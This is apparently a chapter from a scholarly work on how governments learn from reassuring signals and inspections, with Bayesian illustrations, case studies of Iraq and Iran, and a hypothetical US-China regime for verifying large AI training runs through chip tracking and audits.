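When two governments see the same friendly act and still disagree afterwards, they may have started from different beliefs and learned equally from it. Alternatively, one may have refused to learn anything, or the more suspicious one may have taken the act as a trick and grown more suspicious while the other grew more trusting. If both governments agree about what the act means, Bayes's rule allows only the first explanation.

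Suppose, with invented numbers, that one government sees a 40 per cent chance that a rival is an opportunist and another sees a 90 per cent chance. The rival makes a concession that a security seeker would make 80 per cent of the time and an opportunist 20 per cent. Each government should divide its odds that the rival is an opportunist by four, which lowers the first estimate from 40 to 14 per cent and the second from 90 to 69 per cent. Both governments have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 50 to 55 percentage points. Further independent concessions of the same kind would narrow it. After three in total, the estimates would be about 1 and 12 per cent.

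The rule divides the odds by the same number whatever the prior belief. A government that accepts the figures of 80 and 20 per cent but stays at 90 per cent has therefore made an error, and one that rises to 95 has made a worse one. Only a government that started out completely certain could accept the figures and rationally keep the same belief. Staying at 90 or rising to 95 can be rational for a government that rejects those figures. Gates in effect expected the same concessions from a weak opportunist, so he had no reason to learn from them. To show that an observer is biased, a researcher therefore has to know what the observer thinks an opportunist would have done.

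The Purdue experiment comes close to meeting this condition. Yoder and Haynes set the starting odds and told both players the payoffs, so different starting beliefs are unlikely to explain the gap between the cooperators and the defectors. On average both groups moved towards trust, but the defectors moved less. Their smaller shift is a mild form of refusing to learn, although some of the difference could arise if the two groups faced different mixtures of odds and stakes.

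### The same signal and different outlooks

Survey respondents already have opinions about a rival, which makes changes in belief harder to measure but brings the experiment closer to real politics. For *The Price of Peace* (2019), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun ran two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals changed beliefs most among the people who needed reassurance least, which increased the divide in opinion. They attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that suits one's general outlook and look for reasons to dismiss the rest.

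The finding by Kertzer and colleagues fits better with trusting people becoming more trusting while suspicious people stay where they are than with reassurance making hawks more hostile. A wider gap alone is also weak evidence of bias, since the gap grew in the example above when both governments reasoned correctly. The explanation Kertzer and colleagues give is still plausible, and the slow learners at Purdue are consistent with it. In both experiments, the people whom a security seeker most needs to persuade learned least from its signal.

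People also seem to give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on how Americans judge other states' signals, found that respondents treated the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression but did not see even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. Jervis had observed something similar in governments, which notice crises more than restraint. Part of the asymmetry may be reasonable, because a government can send withdrawn troops back, and an opportunist might withdraw some to lower its victim's guard. These risks would justify caution about a small withdrawal more easily than they would justify learning nothing from a large one.

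One popular remedy is to ask people to imagine the rival's point of view. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in a survey experiment on the Chinese and American publics. It changed the policies that people preferred, but often towards escalation. A likely reason is that people who imagine the rival's fear may also imagine the weapons that a frightened rival will buy. If so, empathy alone will not ease a security dilemma, and it may need to be combined with something that makes the rival less dangerous, such as an arms limit that inspectors can check.

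Time pressure probably pushes people towards the deterrence model. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that this model is the intuitive one and that careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. They support this with an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials and a case study of Reagan. Officials who must respond to an ambiguous inspection report within days may therefore adopt the deterrence model before they have looked at the evidence. A treaty can counter this by allowing time for consultation before either side has to announce a conclusion.

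### Why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening it

Governments also signal resolve, meaning their willingness to fight. Most scholars accept that such signals can work, but many doubt that reassurance can. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is harder but not impossible.

One reason is that reassurance usually requires an honest state to give something up. A state that wants to look harmless has to cut its forces, pass up an easy chance to expand or rely on less efficient defensive weapons. Each of these can leave it more exposed to the rival or a third country, even if it is entirely peaceful. By contrast, a leader who intends to fight for a territory can publicly promise never to give it up. Voters may punish a leader who breaks that promise, which discourages bluffing but does not hurt a leader who means it. Public promises are less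 useful for reassurance, because voters seldom punish a leader for being too tough on an adversary. Honest states therefore prefer small gestures, which opportunists can copy without giving up much.

Arms agreements face the same difficulty. In Yoder's view, signing an agreement is a credible sign of good intent only if the agreement favours the other side, since an opportunist would also sign one that favoured itself. The unequal Soviet missile cuts of 1987 met this test, subject to the reservations already described.

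Inspection has one advantage over troop cuts as a signal. Inspectors harm an honest state by learning its secrets, but a penalty for cheating harms it only if a false alarm triggers the penalty. In the earlier illustration of Soviet consent, a cheat declines inspection if the probability of detection is above two thirds. Raising its loss from exposure from 9 to 20 would lower that threshold to 0.30 without making the honest state worse off. Consent would then reveal more, even though inspections were no more intrusive. Iklé's objection still applies, since the cheat has to believe in the penalty.

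A second obstacle arises when the state sending the signal is growing stronger. Suppose that an opportunist could gain 10 by breaking an agreement now, or 30 by breaking it in ten years' time. If it breaks the agreement now, its rivals will act against it and it will lose the later chance. Even if it values later gains at only half their size, waiting is worth 15, so it complies today just as a security seeker would. An opportunist of constant strength could gain only 10 later, worth 5 today, so it would cheat at once. Compliance is therefore almost useless as evidence of a rising state's intentions, although it is informative about a state of constant strength.

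This is a problem for the declining state, which most needs to know the rival's aims early, while it can still act on them. Yoder notes that China generally cooperated with US-led institutions in the early 2000s. Some American observers argued that even a hostile China would do so until it was stronger. A lack of cooperation does not settle a rising state's intentions either, because a friendly one may contribute little to the existing order if a stronger state will maintain it anyway. This made it hard for Britain to judge the protectionist United States of the late nineteenth century.

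Threats, by contrast, become more credible as a state's power grows, because a state that is willing to fight while it is weak will be more willing when it is strong.

Good inspection results may therefore show for years that a rising state is complying, but give little evidence of what it will do later. A worried government has reason to ask how long its inspection rights will last, and whether it could still answer a violation in the agreement's final years. A shift in power can use up the response time that "adequate" verification was meant to secure, even if the inspectors work as well as before.

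Yoder's third obstacle is that an observer may not know which of a state's aims a friendly act reflects. The Soviet Union, for example, was open about missiles while hiding a biological weapons programme. An opportunist can present its cooperation as proof of good intentions on the issues its rival cares about most, and blame any hostile act on some minor dispute. A state showing resolve has less reason to mislead, because it wants concessions on the issues it really values.

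Yoder's case rests mainly on theory and on the kinds of signal that other scholars have proposed. He leaves open the empirical question of how often states can send signals that require no sacrifice from honest senders. The Purdue game does support some of his pessimism. Even in the best conditions, security seekers failed to cooperate with each other about half the time, although players had only one issue in dispute and no rising partner to worry about.

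### Students, voters and governments

One objection to this evidence is that students and survey respondents do not run foreign policy. Yoder and Haynes reply that if officials reason better than undergraduates, the theory's directional predictions should hold at least as well for officials, and cooperation might come closer to the predicted level. They also acknowledge an earlier experiment in which students and military officers made significantly different choices.

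Officials may not reason very differently from the public, however. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) tested members of Israel's parliament in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Costly signals changed the politicians' estimates of an adversary's resolve. How credible they found the signals depended more on their outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. The experiment tested threats, so it supports the findings about reassurance only indirectly.

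Advisers may not correct a leader's errors either. For *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes asked individuals and small groups to judge an adversary's resolve. The groups started with higher estimates than the individuals and changed them less in response to new information. The experiment did not test judgments of hostility, but if groups make those the same way, a cabinet would be harder to reassure than its members individually.

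Governments differ from laboratory players in ways that choosing different participants cannot remove. The students knew the exact odds of meeting an opportunist and saw their partner's first move without error, while governments have to guess the odds and may be unsure whether the friendly act took place at all. Both differences make reassurance harder for governments, as does the risk of losing a war rather than 67 cents. On the other hand, governments employ analysts and can watch a rival for decades, and even a slow learner may change its beliefs after enough consistent signals.

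The direction of the effects found in the laboratory is therefore a better guide to how governments behave than the percentages are. We can reasonably expect riskier gestures to persuade more than safer ones, and some officials to learn less from such gestures than they should. The peak of 54 per cent depends on the payoffs and odds that Yoder and Haynes chose, so it cannot be used to estimate how often two peaceful governments would manage to cooperate.

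## Iraq and Iran: clean inspection results and a convinced opponent

In the laboratory, the more suspicious players learned less from a friendly move than the odds justified, and governments have sometimes responded to inspection results in the same way. Between November 2002 and March 2003, international inspectors made nearly a thousand visits to sites in Iraq and found no active programme of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States and Britain remained confident that the weapons were there and invaded, but they did not find them.

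Iran presents a different problem because some leading opponents of the 2015 nuclear agreement did not dispute inspectors' reports that Iran was complying. They objected to what they expected Iran to do when the agreement's limits expired.

### Weapons destroyed in secret

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it complied. Iraq declared some weapons to UN inspectors and hid others. It secretly destroyed the hidden weapons that summer and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to the Belfer Center's seminar announcement *Cheater's Dilemma*. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* attributes this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being found out if he kept them, which means that inspection had deterred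 him, although nobody outside Iraq could see this.

Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret, which also eliminated most of the proof that they were gone. In 2003 it tried to recover some of this proof by digging for the remains of 157 bombs, built to carry biological agents, that it said it had destroyed in 1991. The remains of 128 were accounted for, including those excavated by earlier inspectors, and liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. This supported Iraq's account but could not show how much anthrax it had made.

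Iraq also kept lying about the past, and denied having had a biological weapons programme until inspectors uncovered it in 1995. That August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large store of documents that it blamed him for hiding. Kamel told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed the old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard the opposite. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, a study of two American intelligence failures, cannot explain who spread the false version or why analysts paid so little attention to the true one. The documents may be part of the reason, since they were vivid proof that Iraq had been hiding things, while analysts had only Kamel's word that nothing was left.

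The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for obstructing them, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. American and British intelligence agencies had relied heavily on the inspectors and did not develop adequate sources of their own to replace them.

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a problem that Iraq's leaders faced because of their past violations. They had to decide how much to reveal when further revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial prevented it. Each admission proved that an earlier declaration had been false, which gave inspectors reason to expect more.

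With invented numbers, suppose that an end to sanctions is worth 10 to a state that once cheated, and that it loses 5 if other governments treat its confession as proof of bad faith. If *r* is the probability that they accept the confession, full disclosure beats continued denial only when

10*r* − 5(1 − *r*) > 0,

which means that *r* must exceed one third. Iraq had reason to put *r* lower than that. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made the removal of Saddam's regime official policy. The position was no better before the war. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, points out that British and American diplomacy included nothing to assure Saddam that he would survive if he disarmed. Threats alone give a state little reason to confess.

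Saddam's own officials made things worse by continuing to behave as if they had something to hide after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Braut-Hegghammer attributes much of this to principal-agent problems, in which subordinates pursue their own interests and the leader cannot easily monitor them. For example, postwar investigators learned that Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger if he found out. An inspector could easily mistake this kind of concealment for a government's attempt to hide a stockpile.

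According to an older explanation, which Jervis draws from the postwar investigations, Saddam was deliberately ambiguous because he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons, even as he tried to persuade the UN that he did not. The 1995 order fits Braut-Hegghammer's explanation better, though a ruler could want both things at different times. Saddam had other motives too, since he feared that the Americans would use inspections to locate and kill him, and his regime saw private interviews between scientists and foreigners as a security threat. Khrushchev had a similar worry about his missile sites.

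### The inspections of 2002–2003

Iraq readmitted the inspectors in November 2002 under threat of war. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the totals for their work up to their withdrawal on 18 March 2003.

| | UN commission (chemical, biological, missiles) | International Atomic Energy Agency (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites visited | 411 | 148 |
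| Sites not inspected before | 88 | 27 |

The commission gave no notice of its visits, and by February it had received prompt access in almost every case, according to a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Inspectors asked to interview 54 scientists in private but were able to interview only 14 that way.

Inspectors did find some violations. The commission ruled that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. It also found 231 illegally imported missile engines and 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical weapons. It found no stockpiles, and none of the mobile biological laboratories that American intelligence had described. The nuclear agency found no evidence of a weapons programme.

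Hans Blix, who led the commission, told the Security Council in June 2003 that the lack of finds could mean that Iraq had destroyed the items or that it had concealed them well (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003). He said that a long list of items remained unaccounted for and that it was up to Iraq to explain them. But he also said it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that something existed merely because it was unaccounted for.

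The American government was applying a different test. When a reporter asked in January 2003 whether an Iraqi refusal amounted to a material breach, the press secretary, Ari Fleischer, replied that the president did not see the matter in legal terms. The question, he said, was whether Saddam had "any intention of disarming" (White House, *Denial and Deception*, 2003). Three days later Secretary of State Colin Powell, in *Briefing on the Iraq Weapons Inspectors' 60-Day Report* (2003), stressed a remark by Blix that Iraq appeared not to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Inspectors can search for weapons, but they cannot measure whether a government has genuinely accepted disarmament. A government with no weapons left to give up and a long record of lying would have found this test almost impossible to pass.

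Powell presented the American evidence publicly to the Security Council in February, which made it harder to retreat. Mayhew and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the INF Treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after the two sides accused each other of violations. They advise governments to raise such concerns early and in private where possible, because positions tend to become fixed once a dispute is public.

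### Four clean rounds

The earlier formula for a single clean inspection extends easily to several. If *q* is the prior belief that the state is cheating, *p* the detection probability in each round, and *n* the number of independent rounds that find nothing, the remaining suspicion is

*q*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / (*q*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 1 − *q*).

Suspicion can be expressed as the probability that the rival has weapons, again using invented figures. An observer who starts at 0.9 and thinks each round of inspections has an even chance of finding any weapons would drop to 0.36 after four clean rounds. A second observer, who also starts at 0.9 but thinks the rival hides things so well that each round has only a 0.1 chance, would still be at about 0.86. The second observer would need 27 clean rounds to get down to the first one's level. An observer who thinks the inspectors have no chance of finding weapons should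 ignore their clean reports.

An observer who believes the rival is a skilled deceiver will therefore find inspections uninformative, and can reach this conclusion without any error in logic. If the observer has made a mistake, it is in the estimate of *p*.

American analysts had reasons to doubt that inspections would find hidden weapons. After the 1991 war they discovered they had badly underestimated Iraq's programmes, and they were determined not to repeat the mistake. In the 1990s inspectors waiting at the front door had seen Iraqis carry records out of the back. Iraqis had also been trained in concealment by the Soviet Union, which had hidden an enormous biological programme from the West.

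But some analysts went further and treated the lack of finds as evidence of successful hiding. One CIA memorandum, which Jervis quotes, said that years of fruitless searches for biological production units "indicate they are well hidden". This inference is partly right. Suppose the observer at 0.9 thinks that Iraq, if it is cheating, is equally likely to be an ordinary cheat, whom each round would catch half the time, or an expert, whom each round would catch one time in ten. After four clean rounds, the probability that Iraq is an expert cheat rises from 45 to about 70 per cent, because an ordinary cheat would probably have been caught. But the probability that Iraq is cheating at all falls from 90 to 76 per cent. A fruitless search can make a skilled deceiver more likely, but it must also make innocence more likely, which the memorandum left out.

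### Evidence that should have been there

Jervis thinks the analysts' central error was that they did not understand, or explain to their readers, how much their conclusions rested on what seemed plausible given Iraq's past. He also faults them for assuming Iraqi deception instead of testing that assumption, which meant that almost no evidence could have changed their minds. When satellite photographs contradicted a crucial claim by Curveball, the defector who was the main source on the mobile laboratories, analysts dismissed the photographs as probable Iraqi deception.

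He suggests asking what else should have been visible if the programmes existed. A revived nuclear programme would have needed many parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the agencies saw Iraq buying only aluminium tubes, which turned out to be for artillery rockets. Mobile laboratories making biological agents would have needed safety measures, and there was no sign of these. A large effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world produced denials. Any one of these gaps might have had another explanation, and scientists can lie, but several independent kinds of evidence that did not depend on how likely inspectors were to detect a programme would have given the agencies a check on their belief that Iraq was hiding everything.

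Analysts were in a poor position to notice the gaps in their evidence. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers abroad to look for information about Iraqi weapons. It did not ask them to report when well-placed people had seen no sign of any, and Jervis doubts that such reports would have reached the analysts even if officers had sent them.

He does not think better methods would have produced the right answer. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had the money and scientists to make more, and had no obvious reason to obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed much the same. In his view, the most reasonable judgement was that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

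That seems right for October 2002, when the agencies wrote their main estimate. It is less convincing for March 2003, after four months of inspections. By then the inspectors had found nothing at what American intelligence considered a key biological weapons site, and had seen the aluminium tubes in use as rocket parts. Neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their conclusions. In their defence, the inspectors had not had time for everything, and an official British inquiry found that they had followed up only half of the British leads. But an empty site that the agencies themselves had picked out should have counted for more than one chosen at random. Jervis suspects that intelligence officers had realised the war was coming whatever they wrote and had stopped examining the evidence very carefully, though he acknowledges that this is conjecture.

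### Would more inspections have prevented the war?

The acceptable level of suspicion depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Some scholars argue, according to a summary of their work on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, that Washington invaded mainly to prevent an Iraqi nuclear weapon, which it expected to shift the balance of power quickly and heavily in Iraq's favour. A government with that fear might not have been satisfied with a suspicion of 0.36. Suppose it puts the harm of a missed programme at 100 and the harm of war at 20. It will prefer war as long as its suspicion is above 0.2. At a detection probability of 0.5, it needs six clean rounds to get below that level, and at 0.1 it needs 35. If each round takes a month, the wait is half a year in the first case and nearly three years in the second.

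The Bush administration did not want to delay the war even for the summer heat, and the troops were already in the region. Jervis thinks further inspections would have come closer to exposing Saddam's double game but could never have proved that he had disarmed. Still, they would have made the war harder to justify, especially in Britain.

The weapons may also have mattered less than this calculation assumes. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into a security school, which holds that the administration acted mainly because of the threat from weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, no inspection result could have satisfied Washington. President Bush later said that he would have gone to war even if he had known the truth about the programmes.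 Jervis finds this believable but doubts that Bush could really know.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, as Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the group's final report, found no written plan to revive the weapons after sanctions ended, but said that Saddam's lieutenants understood this to be his goal.

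The invading governments were probably right that Saddam wanted weapons of mass destruction, but wrong that Iraq had them. He behaved like an opportunist who expected to be caught. Blix told the Council that an effective presence of inspectors would deter Iraq from reviving its weapons programmes, and the record since 1991 supports him. But inspections would have had to continue for as long as Saddam or someone like him ruled, and governments that believed he would never change doubted that other countries would keep up the pressure that long. Their doubt was reasonable, since the sanctions had been weakening for years, but it was a much better reason to bargain for permanent monitoring than to conclude that the weapons existed.

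### Access under the 2015 agreement with Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb, and keep its stockpile of enriched uranium to no more than 300 kilograms. A limit on the number of working centrifuges would last ten years.

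International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had very good access to declared sites, including daily visits to the main enrichment plant at Natanz. They could also monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and the uranium ore supply for 25. A secret bomb programme would therefore have needed secret sources for almost all its materials and equipment.

Undeclared sites were more contentious. If the agency suspected one, it first had to ask Iran for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide, with five votes needed, and Iran had three days to carry out the decision, for a total of 24 days. The voting rule meant that Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection if the Western members voted together.

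Critics said that a 24-day delay would let Iran remove evidence. How serious this was depends on what Iran might have been hiding. Enrichment leaves microscopic traces of uranium that are very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at a workshop in Tehran for months and refurbished the building, but the agency's samples still revealed enriched uranium. Computer simulations of a warhead, or tests of its conventional explosives, need not leave such traces. A single detection probability would therefore be misleading. The delay probably did little to reduce the inspectors' chances of detecting the production of bomb material, which takes large plants and a lot of time.

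Iran faced a version of the cheater's dilemma. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb, which ran until the end of 2003, and had done some further work until 2009. Iran denied this, and the agency's board closed the inquiry so that the agreement could go ahead. In April 2018 Israel showed documents about the old programme that its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu argued that the agreement was based on a lie. If Iran had confessed in 2015, he could not have made this argument, but opponents in Congress might have gained enough votes to stop the agreement.

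### Limits that expire

From January 2016 the agency reported every few months that Iran was within the main limits. The exceptions were minor. Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice rose slightly above the 130-tonne limit in 2016, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. Mike Pompeo, one of the agreement's strongest critics, told senators in April 2018 that he had seen no evidence that Iran was out of compliance. President Trump withdrew from the agreement the following month.

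He objected that the agreement did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region, and that its limits would expire. These reasons had little to do with detection. Even if Iran fully complied, he said, it could reach the verge of a bomb within a short time. President Obama had conceded part of this in 2015, when he said that the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero by the agreement's thirteenth to fifteenth year. The Obama administration put that time at about a year while the limits were in force.

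Iran's promise never to build a bomb did not expire, and neither did ordinary inspection, but other governments would have lost the time to respond. Suppose they need three months to organise a response and inspectors are certain to raise the alarm within two weeks. If Iran needs a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, that leaves plenty of time, but if it needs one week, the uranium will already exist when the inspectors report it. Raising the probability of detection from 0.6 to 1 would not help in that case, because large-scale enrichment would be legal up to the last week.

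Whether the expiry mattered therefore depended on what Iran would want in 2030. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat who voted against his own president, wrote that someone who thought Iran's leaders would moderate should approve the agreement and someone who thought they would not should reject it. He also objected to the 24 days, but he thought the risk that Iran's leaders would not moderate was too great. Fifteen years of perfect inspection reports might not have changed his mind, because Yoder's argument about rising states implies that a patient opportunist that expected to be richer and freer later would have complied until then.

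The defenders reasonably replied that rejecting the agreement would not make its limits last longer. Without it, Iran could approach a bomb within months instead of in 15 years, and with fewer inspectors watching. A critic who was sure of Iran's intentions had to believe that sanctions or force would produce a better result. Inspectors could not help with that judgement about bargaining power either.

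### From the withdrawal to late 2026

After the United States left the nuclear deal and restored its sanctions, Iran stayed within the limits for about a year. It began to exceed them step by step in 2019, and in 2021 it stopped applying the wider access rules and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. A proponent of the spiral model can say that Iran complied until Washington broke its side of the bargain. A proponent of the deterrence model can answer that no civilian need explains uranium at 60 per cent. Both statements are true, and the American withdrawal ended the one test that might have distinguished between the two models, which was to see what Iran did while it was receiving the benefits it had bargained for.

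In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Radio Farda reported that November that the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day of the first attack, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. When the agency asked to visit the damaged sites, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi accused its director general of "malign intent", and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran may be hiding the uranium to make a bomb later. It may also fear that any location the inspectors record will become a target.

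A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear facilities. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant that month. In a November report, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It called the lack of information a serious concern and proposed that Iran readmit inspectors in small technical steps.

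Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify is a gap in the controls, not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. In Iraq in 2003, inspectors could go almost anywhere and found nothing, whereas in Iran they have hardly looked. One enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025, was due for its first inspection on the day the bombing started, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

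If the inspectors return, they will have to compare what they find with the pre-attack figure of 440.9 kilograms. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble or have leaked from broken containers, so the count could well come up short even if Iran has hidden nothing. Iraq failed for 12 years to explain a similar shortfall.

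## A US–China limit on AI training runs: the detection each belief would demand

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Daley sets out a hypothetical agreement to test whether rival governments could monitor such training runs. Under it, the United States and China would declare in advance every run above a set amount of computation, and neither would carry out such a run without monitoring.

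The agreement would give warning without capping how powerful either country's models could be. Daley thinks both countries might want this if they expect development to continue, doubt that a small lead would last, and fear having to mobilise in a hurry after a surprise. A government that expected a lead to be lasting and decisive would have little reason to sign, especially if it was ahead.

In his version, national laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing sites to keep records that are hard to alter. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

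### Chips, power, records and people

A state could break the agreement by misdescribing a declared run, by ignoring the rules for it, by using declared chips for an undeclared run, or by training on chips that inspectors do not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats each of these as a separate thing to check. A rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the chance of catching it is only about as high as the weakest check allows. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching misuse of declared chips but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the overall chance of detection would be about 30 per cent.

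Chips are the most useful thing to track because they are specialised and take up far more space than data or software, which a state can copy and move unseen. Electricity is a poorer guide because it has too many other uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory onwards. But millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of them.

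Satellites can detect large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but AI data centres are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones in the images. Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that searching for secret data centres should only supplement chip tracking, though searching may work for sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

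Baker and colleagues combine the possible checks into six layers. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things like the chips' power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer, if states built it fully, could in principle detect every kind of violation, so if one failed, the others could still catch cheating.

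The number of people involved helps inspectors because each is a potential whistleblower. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees should regularly visit an office secured by the other side, each for the same length of time, so that a long visit wouldn't expose a whistleblower. But a government could confine a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group, which could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

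### From Shavit's proposal to the later reports

The approach goes back to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for enforcing rules on large training runs by monitoring chips. A developer would keep a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and periodic snapshots of the partly trained model. A trusted set of computers would then repeat short, randomly chosen segments to check whether each snapshot led to the next. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. Records made by the chips would help show that the transcript was genuine.

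Jia and others had described the idea of repeating segments of a training run in 2021. In 2023, Choi and others tested ways to spot forged transcripts, and their experiments were encouraging but limited. Other research concerns a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof box and could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden work. According to Baker and colleagues, funders granted $4.1 million for research on such devices in 2024.

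Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible the main measures were and how long they would take to prepare.

| Measure | What it would show | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspectors counting them | Whether declared chips are where their owners say | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow data links between small groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one large model together | High | Under 1 year |
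| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | Whether chips enter or leave | High | Under 2 years |
| Power and network readings, compared with those from approved work | Whether chips are still doing the approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Timed signals to and from chips | Roughly where the chips are | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared run | Whether the record of the run is true | Medium | 1–5 years |
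| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Medium | 2–5 years |

The most interesting early measure is to slow the data links between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, but a much smaller group can use a finished model to answer users' questions. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could check this with cameras and visits, without reading anybody's code. The limit would hamper some permitted work, such as generating video, and better methods of training across distant sites might defeat it.

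### How ready the methods are, and against whom

In a 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful and think states could probably verify many agreements even if the agreements were needed very soon, although most individual methods still require years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that states could get around the technical layers of verification until engineers have built and tested better ones. The layers that rely on people could start with much less preparation.

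The dates probably differ because the two papers assume different levels of access for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors who can enter buildings, install cameras and sometimes read code can make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work, where governments would hardly allow such access. Their plan therefore needs purpose-built devices in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can check a computation without revealing it.

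Baker and colleagues want verification methods that work even against states determined to hide a violation. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that might spend billions of dollars to evade detection, and they want verification to make cheating vastly more expensive, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about technology and secrecy more than about motive. They assume, for instance, that training across many sites will work nearly as well as training at one, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computation a model needs.

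Planning for a determined cheat builds the deterrence model into the verification standard. Engineers have good reason to do this, because a system that can catch such a cheat should also work against a milder rival. But a method that isn't ready for an opportunist with a state's resources might already be good enough for two security seekers.

### Sampling declared chips

Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors choose chips at random and, to keep the example simple, recognise every misused chip they examine. The chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one misused chip is

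1 − 0.99ⁿ.

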